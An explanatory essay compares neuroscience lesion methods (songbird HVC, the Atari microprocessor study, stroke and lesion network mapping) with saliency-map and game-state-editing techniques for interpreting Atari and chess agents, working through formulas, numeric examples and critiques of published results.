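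Otchy and colleagues found the likely reason in HVC, a region that controls the timing of the song and receives excitation from Nif. They destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, and examined the four birds that had lost more than 80% of it. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC can apparently produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after a sudden loss of input.

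The drug might instead have leaked into HVC. To check, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change. They also built a computer model in which HVC's neurons adjust their sensitivity to restore their usual activity. The simulated song slowed down, broke off early and then recovered, as the real one did. This result fits their explanation but does not rule out others.

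The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex ruined their timing, yet rats with much larger permanent lesions there performed normally when tested five to ten days later. Activating the motor cortex with light also disrupted this behavior, which had survived the lesions, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

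Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish between *permissive* and *instructive* roles. A region is permissive if a behaviour requires its activity at the time but does not depend on information from it. A region is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires and that is not available elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for an adult's song. The experiments on MT are more convincing because the direction of the monkey's errors depended on which neurons the researchers stimulated, and stimulating a merely permissive region would not produce that pattern.

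Behavior can recover without a return to the old mechanism. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC disrupted the birds' song for 30 to 90 days. The song then became very similar to the original again, while some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

Blurring part of an agent's screen can mislead in the same way as silencing Nif, because the unfamiliar image may disrupt processing in later layers regardless of what information the blurred part held.

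### A transistor for Donkey Kong

It is hard to tell how often lesion studies of the brain mislead, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a machine that engineers fully understand, the processor of the Atari console whose games are used in most research on saliency maps for agents. The processor has 3,510 transistors, and an exact simulation of it can run the original games.

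In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the few hundred left over, some stopped only one game when removed. By the usual reasoning about lesions, a transistor needed for Donkey Kong but for neither of the other games is specialized for Donkey Kong.

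Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". A transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers. That one game needs the circuit to start and another does not is weak evidence of the transistor's function or of which other games would need it. A double dissociation, in which one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders, would not solve this problem. The two transistors would differ, but neither would have a function specific to its game.

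Each transistor was necessary for the game that failed without it. The mistake was to describe its function in terms of the games that the researchers happened to test. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor were running a single operation, such as the same sum repeatedly. They also accept that removing larger parts, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly finds that the video card is necessary for the display, but does not learn how the computer works.

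A processor is an imperfect model of a brain because it cannot reorganise after damage and its parts are less redundant. These differences arguably make it an easier case for lesion studies, since each lesion is clean and its effects are permanent.

It is easy to make the same mistake with agents. If removing a unit from a network ruins play in Breakout whenever a tunnel is open, someone may call it a tunnel unit, though it might compute something much more general that matters most when a tunnel is open.

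### Lesions that nobody placed

Most evidence about which regions of the human brain are necessary for a function comes from strokes and injuries. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, call the mapping of symptoms to lesions the gold standard for causal claims about brain and behaviour. They report that, in some studies, the location of the damage accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term language problems. But predicting severity well does not establish which of the damaged regions is responsible.

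Naturally occurring lesions aren't randomly assigned, so the warning from Bridgeford and colleagues about non-random conditions applies. People with damage to a region may also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. With strokes, one such difference is damage to other regions, because strokes follow the arteries and regions that share a blood supply tend to be damaged together.

Suppose that damage to region A always causes a certain deficit and damage to region B never does. Of 100 patients, 50 have damage to A. B is damaged in 40 of those 50, but in only 5 of the others. A researcher who looks only at B will find the deficit in 40 of the 45 patients with damage there (89%) and in 10 of the 55 without it (18%), so B will look crucial even though damage to it never causes the deficit. Only the 15 patients with damage to just one of the two regions could show which region is responsible,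 and a real study may have very few such patients.

The way patients are selected adds to the problem. All the patients whom Fridriksson and colleagues studied had had a stroke in the left half of the brain and had aphasia, an impairment of language. Such a sample can show which kinds of damage go with which kinds of error, but because it includes no one without aphasia, it can't show how often the same damage leaves language intact.

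The results of lesion-symptom mapping can also vary substantially with the settings of the analysis, as Moore, Rorden and colleagues note in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*. They combined real scans from 959 stroke survivors with simulated symptoms and ran 384,780 analyses.

### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places. *Lesion network mapping* is meant to explain this by finding a network that all the lesions have in common. For each patient, researchers use scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. They then combine the resulting maps across patients. More than 200 papers have used the method since 2015, and some clinical trials use it to choose targets for brain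 stimulation.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that the published networks for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and schizophrenia look much alike. They showed that the basic method reduces to

map = Σ (M × C).

Here *C* is a table of how strongly each pair of regions correlates in healthy people, and *M* records which regions are damaged in each patient. The multiplication selects the rows of *C* for the damaged regions, and the sum adds them. *C* is the same for every condition.

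In a small example, a hub's activity correlates at 0.6 with every other region, while the other regions correlate with each other at only 0.1. Ten patients with one condition have lesions in ten different regions, and ten patients with another condition have lesions in ten others. For each condition, averaging the lesioned regions' rows of the correlation matrix gives 0.6 at the hub and less than 0.2 everywhere else. Both maps therefore show the hub as the most important region, even though no patient has a lesion there and the two groups share no damaged region.

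Real data behave somewhat like this. When van den Heuvel and colleagues shuffled lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their actions around the brain 1,000 times, the median correlation between the shuffled maps and the original was 0.75. A random mixture of 100 lesions with various symptoms gave a map that correlated at 0.93 with the one for recovery from addiction. However, the average absolute correlation across 102 published networks was 0.40. That is higher than one would expect for unrelated conditions, but maps with that correlation share only 16% of their variance.

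Defenders of the method say they already knew about the overlap and correct for it. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two of its leading users, reanalysed their data and found results specific to each condition. They rely on specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Fox concedes that his group had not published clear instructions for these tests. Van den Heuvel doubts that further tests can repair a method that draws every network from one table. František Váša, a researcher at King's College London who works on neither side, takes a position between the two because he thinks the critique did not show that the maps contain no specific information.

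Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, used the shuffling as a test. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and looked for regions where the real map exceeded what random placement produces. The threshold is therefore higher for hubs than for other regions. Networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed the test, and the one for visual deficits lay mainly in the visual system, as expected. No network passed for migraine, artificial lesions or a random mixture of real lesions.

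The mixed lesions came from real patients, and so had natural positions, yet they did not produce a false network, which is reassuring. The migraine result is harder to interpret because it rests on only 11 lesions, so the test might have missed a real network. The critique seems right about maps made without such a test, but too sweeping if it means that the method can never find anything specific. A map that passes the test still shows only where the lesions' usual connections converge. Showing that the network causes the symptom would require intervening on it.

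### Lessons for testing agents

- Predict what an intervention should leave unchanged as well as what it should change, and look for a double dissociation before giving a part its own function.
- Confirm that the intervention did what it was meant to do, and repeat the procedure with a sham or randomly placed version.
- Vary the strength of the intervention, because a weak one may miss a real effect and a strong one may disturb parts that nobody meant to touch.
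- Measure the effect immediately and again later, and disable likely substitutes together, before concluding that a part is unnecessary.
- Put most trust in conclusions that recording, removal and stimulation all support, because each method can fail in a different way.

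## How saliency maps are computed and what each one changes

Most saliency methods change a network's input and measure how its output responds, so they already intervene on the pixels, though not on the game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) divides the methods into three groups. Gradient methods measure the effect of tiny changes, perturbation methods blur or cover part of the image, and propagation methods pass a score backwards through the network. Some agents also contain an attention module, whose weights researchers can display as a map.

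The meaning of a bright region depends on what the method changed, by how much, and which output it measured. In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's input, *s′* is the same input after a change, and Q(s, a) is the network's Q-value for action *a*.

### Gradients

The simplest map uses the *Jacobian*, which gives the slope of each output with respect to each pixel. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive it by approximating the network near the current image s₀ with a weighted sum of pixels:

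Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀.

Each pixel has a weight in *w*. If the weight is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.03. Researchers often colour pixels by the absolute value of the weight, so these maps don't show whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the Q-value.

A gradient correctly measures the causal effect of changing one input to the network while holding the others fixed, but only for tiny changes. Suppose an agent's value estimate rises by 1 point as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.2, and then levels off. If the pixel is now at 0.9, the gradient is zero and the pixel appears dark on the map, although setting its brightness to 0 would lower the estimate by 1 point.

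Two common variants average many gradients. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. *Integrated gradients* averages them along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 0.9 is 1/0.9, and multiplying by 0.9 gives the full point. SmoothGrad would still give about zero unless the noise often pushed the brightness below 0.2. The drawback of integrated gradients is that the half-faded images along the path never occur in the game.

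Gradient maps are often hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues say this is because the direction in which the output changes fastest rarely corresponds to anything that could happen on the screen, such as the ball moving. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) add in *Explain Your Move* that the method needs access to the inside of a network, so it doesn't work for programs like the chess engine Stockfish, which isn't fully differentiable.

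### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change with a clear meaning, so they blurred one small area at a time:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M.

Here *I* is the current frame and *A* is a blurred copy of it. *M* is a mask that is close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fades towards 0 further away, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result matches the blurred copy near (i, j) and the original everywhere else, with a smooth transition. On a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, the mask had a standard deviation of 5 pixels. They then scored the area by how much the two outputs changed:

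policy map: S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²
value map: S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

In the policy map, π stands for the *logits*, one number per action, which the network converts into probabilities using *softmax*. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The double bars mean adding up the squared changes in all the logits. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred frames for each real one, and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen.

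"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" interprets the change in output as an approximate slope in the direction from the sharp image to the blurred one. Moving in that direction makes the position of anything in the blurred area less certain. The paper hypothesizes that this is why its maps are easier to understand than Jacobian maps.

The formula squares the change, which removes its sign and exaggerates large effects, since doubling the change quadruples the score. Blurring an evenly coloured area leaves it as it was, so an empty background gets a score near zero whatever the agent has learned. This is a particular problem for tunnels, which are gaps in the bricks, because a blur can affect them only by smearing in colour from the bricks around them. Puri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in chess, where their method removes pieces and therefore can't show that an empty square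 matters.

### Covering an object

Iyer and colleagues found single pixels too hard to interpret and scored whole objects. Their program slides a small picture of each type of object across the frame to find where it appears. It then paints over one object with the background colour and subtracts the new Q-value from the old one:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a).

This score is positive for a "good" object, whose removal lowers the estimate, and negative for a "bad" one. In Ms. Pac-Man, one would expect most pellets to have positive scores and most ghosts to have negative ones.

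Painting over an object removes information but may also add some. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey square that raises an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so it usually works as a deletion, but Huber and colleagues found that the fill colour affected how well each method scored on their tests. Some deletions produce impossible frames, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. In chess, where a position without a king is illegal, Puri and colleagues never remove one.

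### SARFA and a worked example

Puri and colleagues object that both these formulas highlight features unrelated to the action. In one of their chess positions, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every White move worse, so both formulas highlight it. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different bishop move without changing the value of the move White plays. This changes the policy as a whole, so Greydanus and colleagues' formula highlights the pawn too.

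Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two numbers. The first is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action *â*:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), with P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) ÷ Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

For the second, they leave out the chosen action and compute the softmax over the remaining ones, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart these two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical, and

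K = 1 ÷ (1 + D_KL)

turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp).

An invented example shows how the formulas differ. A Pac-Man agent at a junction assigns a Q-value of 2 to going left, 1 to going up and 0 to going right, so it goes left. Masking a spare life at the bottom of the screen lowers all three values by 1. Masking a pellet on the left lowers only the value of going left. Masking a ghost above the junction raises only the value of going up, by 2.

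| Masked object | Q-values afterwards (left, up, right) | Best action afterwards | Object masking | Half the squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare life | 1, 0, −1 | Left | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pellet on the left | 1, 1, 0 | Left or up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Ghost above | 2, 3, 0 | Up | 0 | 2 | 0.55 |

For the pellet, the softmax probability of going left falls from 67% to 42%, so Δp is 0.24. The other two Q-values stay the same, so K is 1 and the score, which is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, is 0.39. For the ghost, the probability of going left falls from 67% to 26%, so Δp is 0.41. Going up's share of the remaining probability rises from 73% to 95%, which gives a D_KL of 0.17, a K of 0.85 and a score of 0.55.

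The ghost's high score conflicts with Puri and colleagues' statement that a feature should score low if changing it alters the expected rewards of other actions. Masking the ghost changes only those rewards. But Δp grows when masking raises another action's expected reward, because the probabilities must add up to one. K is meant to correct for this, but it only compares the remaining actions with each other. If masking the ghost had raised the expected rewards of both up and right by 2, their shares would have stayed the same, K would have been 1, and the score would have been even higher, at 0.62.

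The correction is stronger when there are many alternatives, as in chess. If 30 other moves start out equal and removing a piece makes one of them dominate, K falls towards 0.23. In the Pac-Man example, however, K cannot fall below 0.76, no matter how much the value of going up increases.

SARFA's score for the ghost is arguably right. With the ghost masked, the agent would go up instead of left, so its choice depends more clearly on the ghost than on the pellet. Object masking gives the ghost a score of zero because it measures only changes in the value of going left, which the ghost doesn't affect. At least in this case, the error seems to be in the description of SARFA.

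Because the policy map uses the squared change, a region can be bright even though blurring it does not change the policy. The spare life is an example if the three numbers are logits, as they would be in the agent that Greydanus and colleagues used. Blurring it lowers all three by 1, which leaves the action probabilities at 67%, 24% and 9%, but the policy map would still give it a score of 1.5, three times that of the pellet. Huber and colleagues found related evidence when they randomized the weights of the output layer. This changed the maps much more when the formula counted only the chosen action.

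SARFA has a weakness because its softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the game were a hundredth as large, the agent could make all the same choices, but the pellet and the ghost would both score about 0.004.

### Relevance propagation and attention weights

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* changes nothing in the input. It starts with an output, such as a Q-value of 10, and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then among those in the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron *j* passes on all of its relevance R_j, and each neuron *i* below adds up what it receives:

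Σᵢ R(i←j) = R_j and R_i = Σⱼ R(i←j).

The total therefore stays at 10 all the way down. Different rules divide the relevance in different ways. A natural choice is to divide it in proportion to each input's contribution, which is its activity times its weight. For the bottom layers of Atari agents, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists a rule based on squared weights:

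R(i←j) = w²ᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ w²ᵢⱼ × R_j.

If a neuron with a relevance of 10 has two inputs with weights 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 9 and 1. This rule does not use pixel brightness, so a black pixel can receive as much relevance as a white one.

In a network with a single layer and no constant term, dividing the output among the inputs by contribution gives each input the same score as setting it to zero would. In a deep network the two scores generally differ, and a pixel's relevance is no longer the effect of any particular change. It is better thought of as the pixel's share of the output, and its usefulness depends on the rule for dividing the output.

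Beylier and colleagues used this method for their comparison of Breakout agents, because it gives sharp maps at low cost. For each object *o*, they computed

h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ [Rₖ × (relevance that neuron *k* passes to the pixels of *o*)],

where *k* runs over the neurons in the last hidden layer that together hold at least 90% of the relevance. They used 50 frames and kept them the same throughout training. Adding up pixels favours large objects such as the wall of bricks, so a difference between two agents on the same frames means more than either agent's percentage. The heavy focus of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks also appeared when the researchers used two gradient methods and a perturbation method. That makes it unlikely to be a quirk of one formula, but they state that such profiles alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

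Attention weights come from the agent itself. In a typical design, a module gives each location *i* on the screen a score eᵢ, converts the scores into weights, and passes on a weighted sum of the information vᵢ from all locations:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eₖ), output = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ.

Researchers record the weights αᵢ during ordinary play and display them. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect. If one location has a weight of 0.9 and a *v* of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a *v* of 5, the output is 0.5 and comes entirely from the second location. Earlier layers have usually mixed in information from neighbouring pixels, so a location's *v* may describe things elsewhere on the screen.

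Chen and colleagues compared methods by trying to reconstruct the agent's move from a map. They found the action each feature supported most, took a vote across features, and checked how often the winning action matched the agent's choice. Maps based on perturbations did better than earlier work based on attention. However, the researchers gave features near the agent more weight in the vote, partly because distant food and ghosts often scored highly, which conflicted with their knowledge of Pac-Man. Distant food may well affect an estimate of long-term return. Limiting its influence may help to predict moves, but it also makes the comparison a weaker test of the maps.

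### Recording, stimulation and lesions of the input

| Map | What changes | Nearest counterpart in neuroscience | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Nothing | Recording | Later layers may not use what gets a high weight |
| Relevance propagation | Nothing | None | The score depends on the rule for dividing the output |
| Gradient | Each pixel, by a tiny amount | Very weak stimulation | Larger changes may have different effects |
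| Blur | A patch of the screen | Partial lesion of the input | The blurred frame never occurs in the game |
| Object masking | A whole object on the screen | Lesion of the input | Other objects may provide the same information |
| SARFA | A whole piece in chess and Go, a blurred patch in Atari games | Full or partial lesion of the input | The score depends on the units of reward |

The contrast between brain imaging and lesions therefore only partly fits saliency maps. A map of attention weights has the same weakness as a brain scan, but a map made by masking has different weaknesses. Masking removes some of the information the agent's network receives but leaves the network intact, whereas a lesion removes part of the brain itself. Masking is more like covering part of the screen a monkey is watching than damaging its area MT.

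In some ways this makes the experiment cleaner, because a researcher can give the same network the same frame with and without the mask, and the network has no time to reorganise. But the change is often unnatural, and the measured effect is a shift in one output on one frame, which doesn't show whether the agent would play differently over the following seconds.

### Features that cover for each other

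Most of these methods change one feature at a time, and Puri and colleagues warn that this can produce incorrect maps when features depend on one another. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a bill needs a simple majority. If all three support the bill, it still passes after any one of them withdraws, so removing one party at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Similarly, if either of two ghosts would be enough to keep an agent out of a corridor, removing one ghost at a time could suggest that neither matters.

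A party's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If any two of three parties can pass a bill, the second party to join is always decisive. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a value of ⅓. The same calculation applies to an agent, with the input features as the parties and the probability of an action as the result of the vote.

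Other methods cover many features at once at random. RISE, one of those that Huber and colleagues tested, multiplies the image by *N* random masks and scores pixel λ by

S(λ) = (1 ÷ pN) Σᵢ Q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ),

where *p* is the probability that a cell of the mask stays visible. This is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that leave the pixel uncovered. LIME divides the image into patches, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the patches that remain. Because the deletions are random, these methods avoid the confusion that arises when strokes damage neighbouring regions together. But an image with half of its patches missing is even less like anything the agent met in training.

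Shapley values also require a decision about what it means for a feature to be missing. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent treats a placeholder, such as a black square, as real input unless it was trained to treat it as missing information. They prefer to average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to features that have no effect on the agent.

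Their example is a self-driving car that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. The first sign shows a right arrow and "10 miles", and the second shows a left arrow and "2 miles". On the car's route, "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. Averaging over the situations the car visits therefore gives the arrow and the distance equal credit, 0.25 each, for raising the probability of a right turn from 50% to 100%.

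The alternative is to fill in the missing feature at random, regardless of the known one. The arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which matches what the car's behaviour causally depends on. But this requires asking what the car would do at a sign that points right and reads 2 miles, which it has never seen. Beechey and colleagues consider the answers to such questions uninterpretable when the combination is not a valid state. Finding causes still requires some question of this kind, because the effects of two features that always occur together can be distinguished only by varying one without the other. The choice of new combinations to show the agent therefore matters a great deal.

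### Maps of the action and maps of the value

Two maps of the same frame can look quite different and both be right, because the information that determines how well things are going need not determine what to do. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that estimates the state value V and the advantage A of each action separately and then combines them into Q-values. They mapped the two parts with the absolute gradients

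|∇ₛV(s)| and |∇ₛA(s, a*)|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows saliency maps for two frames from the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was directly in front. This makes sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road. However, two frames are only an illustration.

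A map of a Q-value combines changes in the state value with changes in the advantage. In the Pac-Man example, each Q-value is the average over the three actions plus a remainder, the advantage, which is how Wang and colleagues' network divides it. The average equals the state value defined earlier only if the agent picks all actions equally often. Masking the spare life lowers the average by 1 and leaves the advantage of going left unchanged. Masking the pellet lowers the average by ⅓ and the advantage by ⅔. Object masking therefore gives the spare life and the pellet the same score of 1. Masking the ghost raises the average by ⅔ and lowers the advantage by ⅔, so the ghost's score is 0.

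State value can easily dominate such a map. Wang and colleagues report that for an agent trained on Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the best action was on average about 0.04 better than the second best. If masking an object lowered every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of the state value, the object's score would be almost four times the average gap between the two best actions, even though the agent would still choose the same action.

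Huber and colleagues saw this difference in practice. Every other method they tested regularly highlighted the game score, which is a good guide to the state value, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. SARFA also did best at finding the pixels that restored the advantage of an action, whereas covering squares of the screen worked better for the state value. Neither kind of map is wrong about the score display, because SARFA maps concern the agent's choice of action while the others concern its expected points.

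Beechey and colleagues also distinguish an estimate of the return from the return itself. If the car turned left at the first junction, its route to the destination would be the same length. The arrow therefore explains why the car turns right but doesn't affect how far it drives.

The contrast is even sharper in tic-tac-toe. Two perfect players always draw, so the predicted return is zero on every board and a map of the prediction is blank. Beechey and colleagues measured how each square affects the agent's actual result through its choice of move. When the opponent had two marks in a row and the agent had to block, those two marks got the highest scores. Someone who saw only the map of the prediction might conclude that the agent was ignoring the threat.

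### Chess puzzles and human judgement

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. They recruited 40 players with Elo ratings from 1600 to 2000, roughly the level of good club players, and gave them 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

| Condition | Puzzles solved | Average time |
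|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method as "marginally better" than no map, but the last row of the table shows that they cut the success rate by more than half and made players slower. The introduction reports that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% over existing approaches, which doesn't match the table either. At least one of these accounts must be wrong, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

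The table also gives no margins of error. If each condition had about 150 of the 600 answers, the 16-percentage-point gap between SARFA and no map would be almost three standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence if the answers were independent, but answers from the same player or to the same puzzle are not.

Even if SARFA did help these players, this would not show that its maps are faithful to the chess engine. Each puzzle has one correct move, and a SARFA map highlights the pieces that matter for the move the engine chose, so when the engine is right, the map hints at the solution. A grandmaster could help just as much by circling the important pieces by hand, and that would reveal nothing about how the engine works.

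A faithful map could also be unhelpful. White's queen affects the engine's estimate of the position, but a map that shows this may distract a player who is looking for a tactic. If an engine finds good moves for odd reasons, an accurate map of it might be worse than no map.

In a second test, Puri and colleagues had three players rated above 2200 mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and took the majority view as the right answer. SARFA matched it better than the older methods did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, which means it would score a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. Huber and colleagues object that the test measures agreement with human reasoning, not the agent's. They also warn that user studies may only measure how convincing a map looks.

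Saliency maps have not consistently helped users across studies. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether three object maps came from the same clip. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes an earlier study in which saliency maps did not help people understand agents' strategies any better than the same moments of play without maps. This null result is equally weak evidence about faithfulness, since an accurate map may be hard to interpret.

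## Editing the state of the game

A researcher can edit the object positions that a game stores before it draws the picture, whereas a blur or a mask changes the picture afterward. To test whether a Breakout agent depends on the ball, for example, a researcher can change the ball's stored horizontal position. The game then draws a sharp ball in the new place and plain background in the old one. In the next frames the ball travels on from its new position, so the researcher can see how the agent plays as well as how one output changes. If the researcher only paints over the ball, the game still tracks it, and it still bounces off the paddle.

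Atrey and colleagues prefer to test claims about objects by editing the game's state, because this leaves the drawing routine intact. The original Atari programs don't provide convenient access to the state, so the team used *Toybox*, a set of rewritten games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

An edited image can be unfamiliar to the agent even when the game itself has drawn it. Most Atari agents receive the last four frames together, which lets them detect motion. If a researcher moves the ball and immediately measures the response, the ball appears to jump between the three older frames and the newest one. Redrawing all four frames avoids this. The edit may also create a state that the agent's own play never reaches, such as a tunnel on the left for an agent that always digs on the right.

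### Distortions, semantics-preserving edits and fat-hand edits

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by what changes besides the pixels. A *distortion* changes only the pixels. A *semantics-preserving* edit changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study. A *fat-hand* edit is meant to change one thing but also changes other things that matter, like a thick finger pressing two keys at once. The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling research.

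| Type of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the whole board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

An edit's type can depend on the concept. For example, mirroring a Breakout board preserves "there is a tunnel in the wall" but not "there is a tunnel on the left". Most saliency methods produce distortions, although masking a whole object may sometimes be one of the other two types of edit.

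The scheme has no name for an edit that deliberately changes only the concept under study, such as filling in a tunnel. A test of causal dependence needs this kind of edit. Semantics-preserving edits are useful for the complementary test, in which the agent's response should stay the same.

### A moved tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues edited the game's state to test three claims about agents trained with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They trained each agent for 40 million steps, then looked for striking or popular interpretations of its saliency maps.

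"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tested the claim that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, which are gaps in the bricks. In the original frame, the region around a tunnel was highly salient. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the salience should follow the tunnel when it moves. The paper shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and then mirrored the ball and the paddle along with them. The salience did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and the mirrored boards did not produce mirrored maps. The paper concluded that location on the screen confounds the link between tunnels and salience, or at least that the link depends heavily on location.

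This result is evidence against the strategy claim but not against the map. If the map faithfully shows how much the outputs respond to each region, then a bright gap on one side and a dim gap on the other mean that the network responds to the two differently, which is a useful finding about a network that has not learned a general concept of a tunnel. If the map is unfaithful, the network could depend on the moved gap even though salience there is low, and the experiment would reveal little about the agent's strategy. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because it measures only salience.

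Even if the saliency map is faithful, the experiment refutes only the general claim. Atrey and colleagues are careful about this in one place, where they write that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". An agent that always digs on one side might aim at gaps there and nowhere else. Their method assumes that a learned policy should treat equivalent boards alike, but training rewards an agent only for playing well on the boards it encounters. Shifting the wall by less than the width of a brick also produces boards that never occur in ordinary play.

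The most direct way to check whether an agent aims at the tunnel would be to record what it does with the paddle. The earlier Toybox test with a single blocking brick did this, and the agents' shots landed in the same places wherever the nearly finished tunnel was. This is stronger evidence that the agents don't aim at the tunnel than any change in a saliency map would be.

### Four edits to Amidar's score

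In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may be using the score as a clock. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route has the same score at the same point each time, and it could learn which move to make at each score.

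They tested this with four edits to the displayed score. In 50 samples for each condition, they recorded the agent's reward and the average salience of the score display over the first 1,000 steps. All four edits changed the agent's reward, mostly because it died sooner, and some did much more harm than others. But the salience of the score over time stayed close to what it was in the unedited game.

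For each edit, they then correlated the change in reward with the change in salience over time.

| Edit to the score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

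The text of the paper describes all but one of the correlations for object masking as insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters less than it seems, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent observations. Reward and salience at one step are closely related to those at the next, so the true uncertainty is much larger. The correlations are also weak, and even the highest for object masking, 0.274, corresponds to only 7.5% of the variance.

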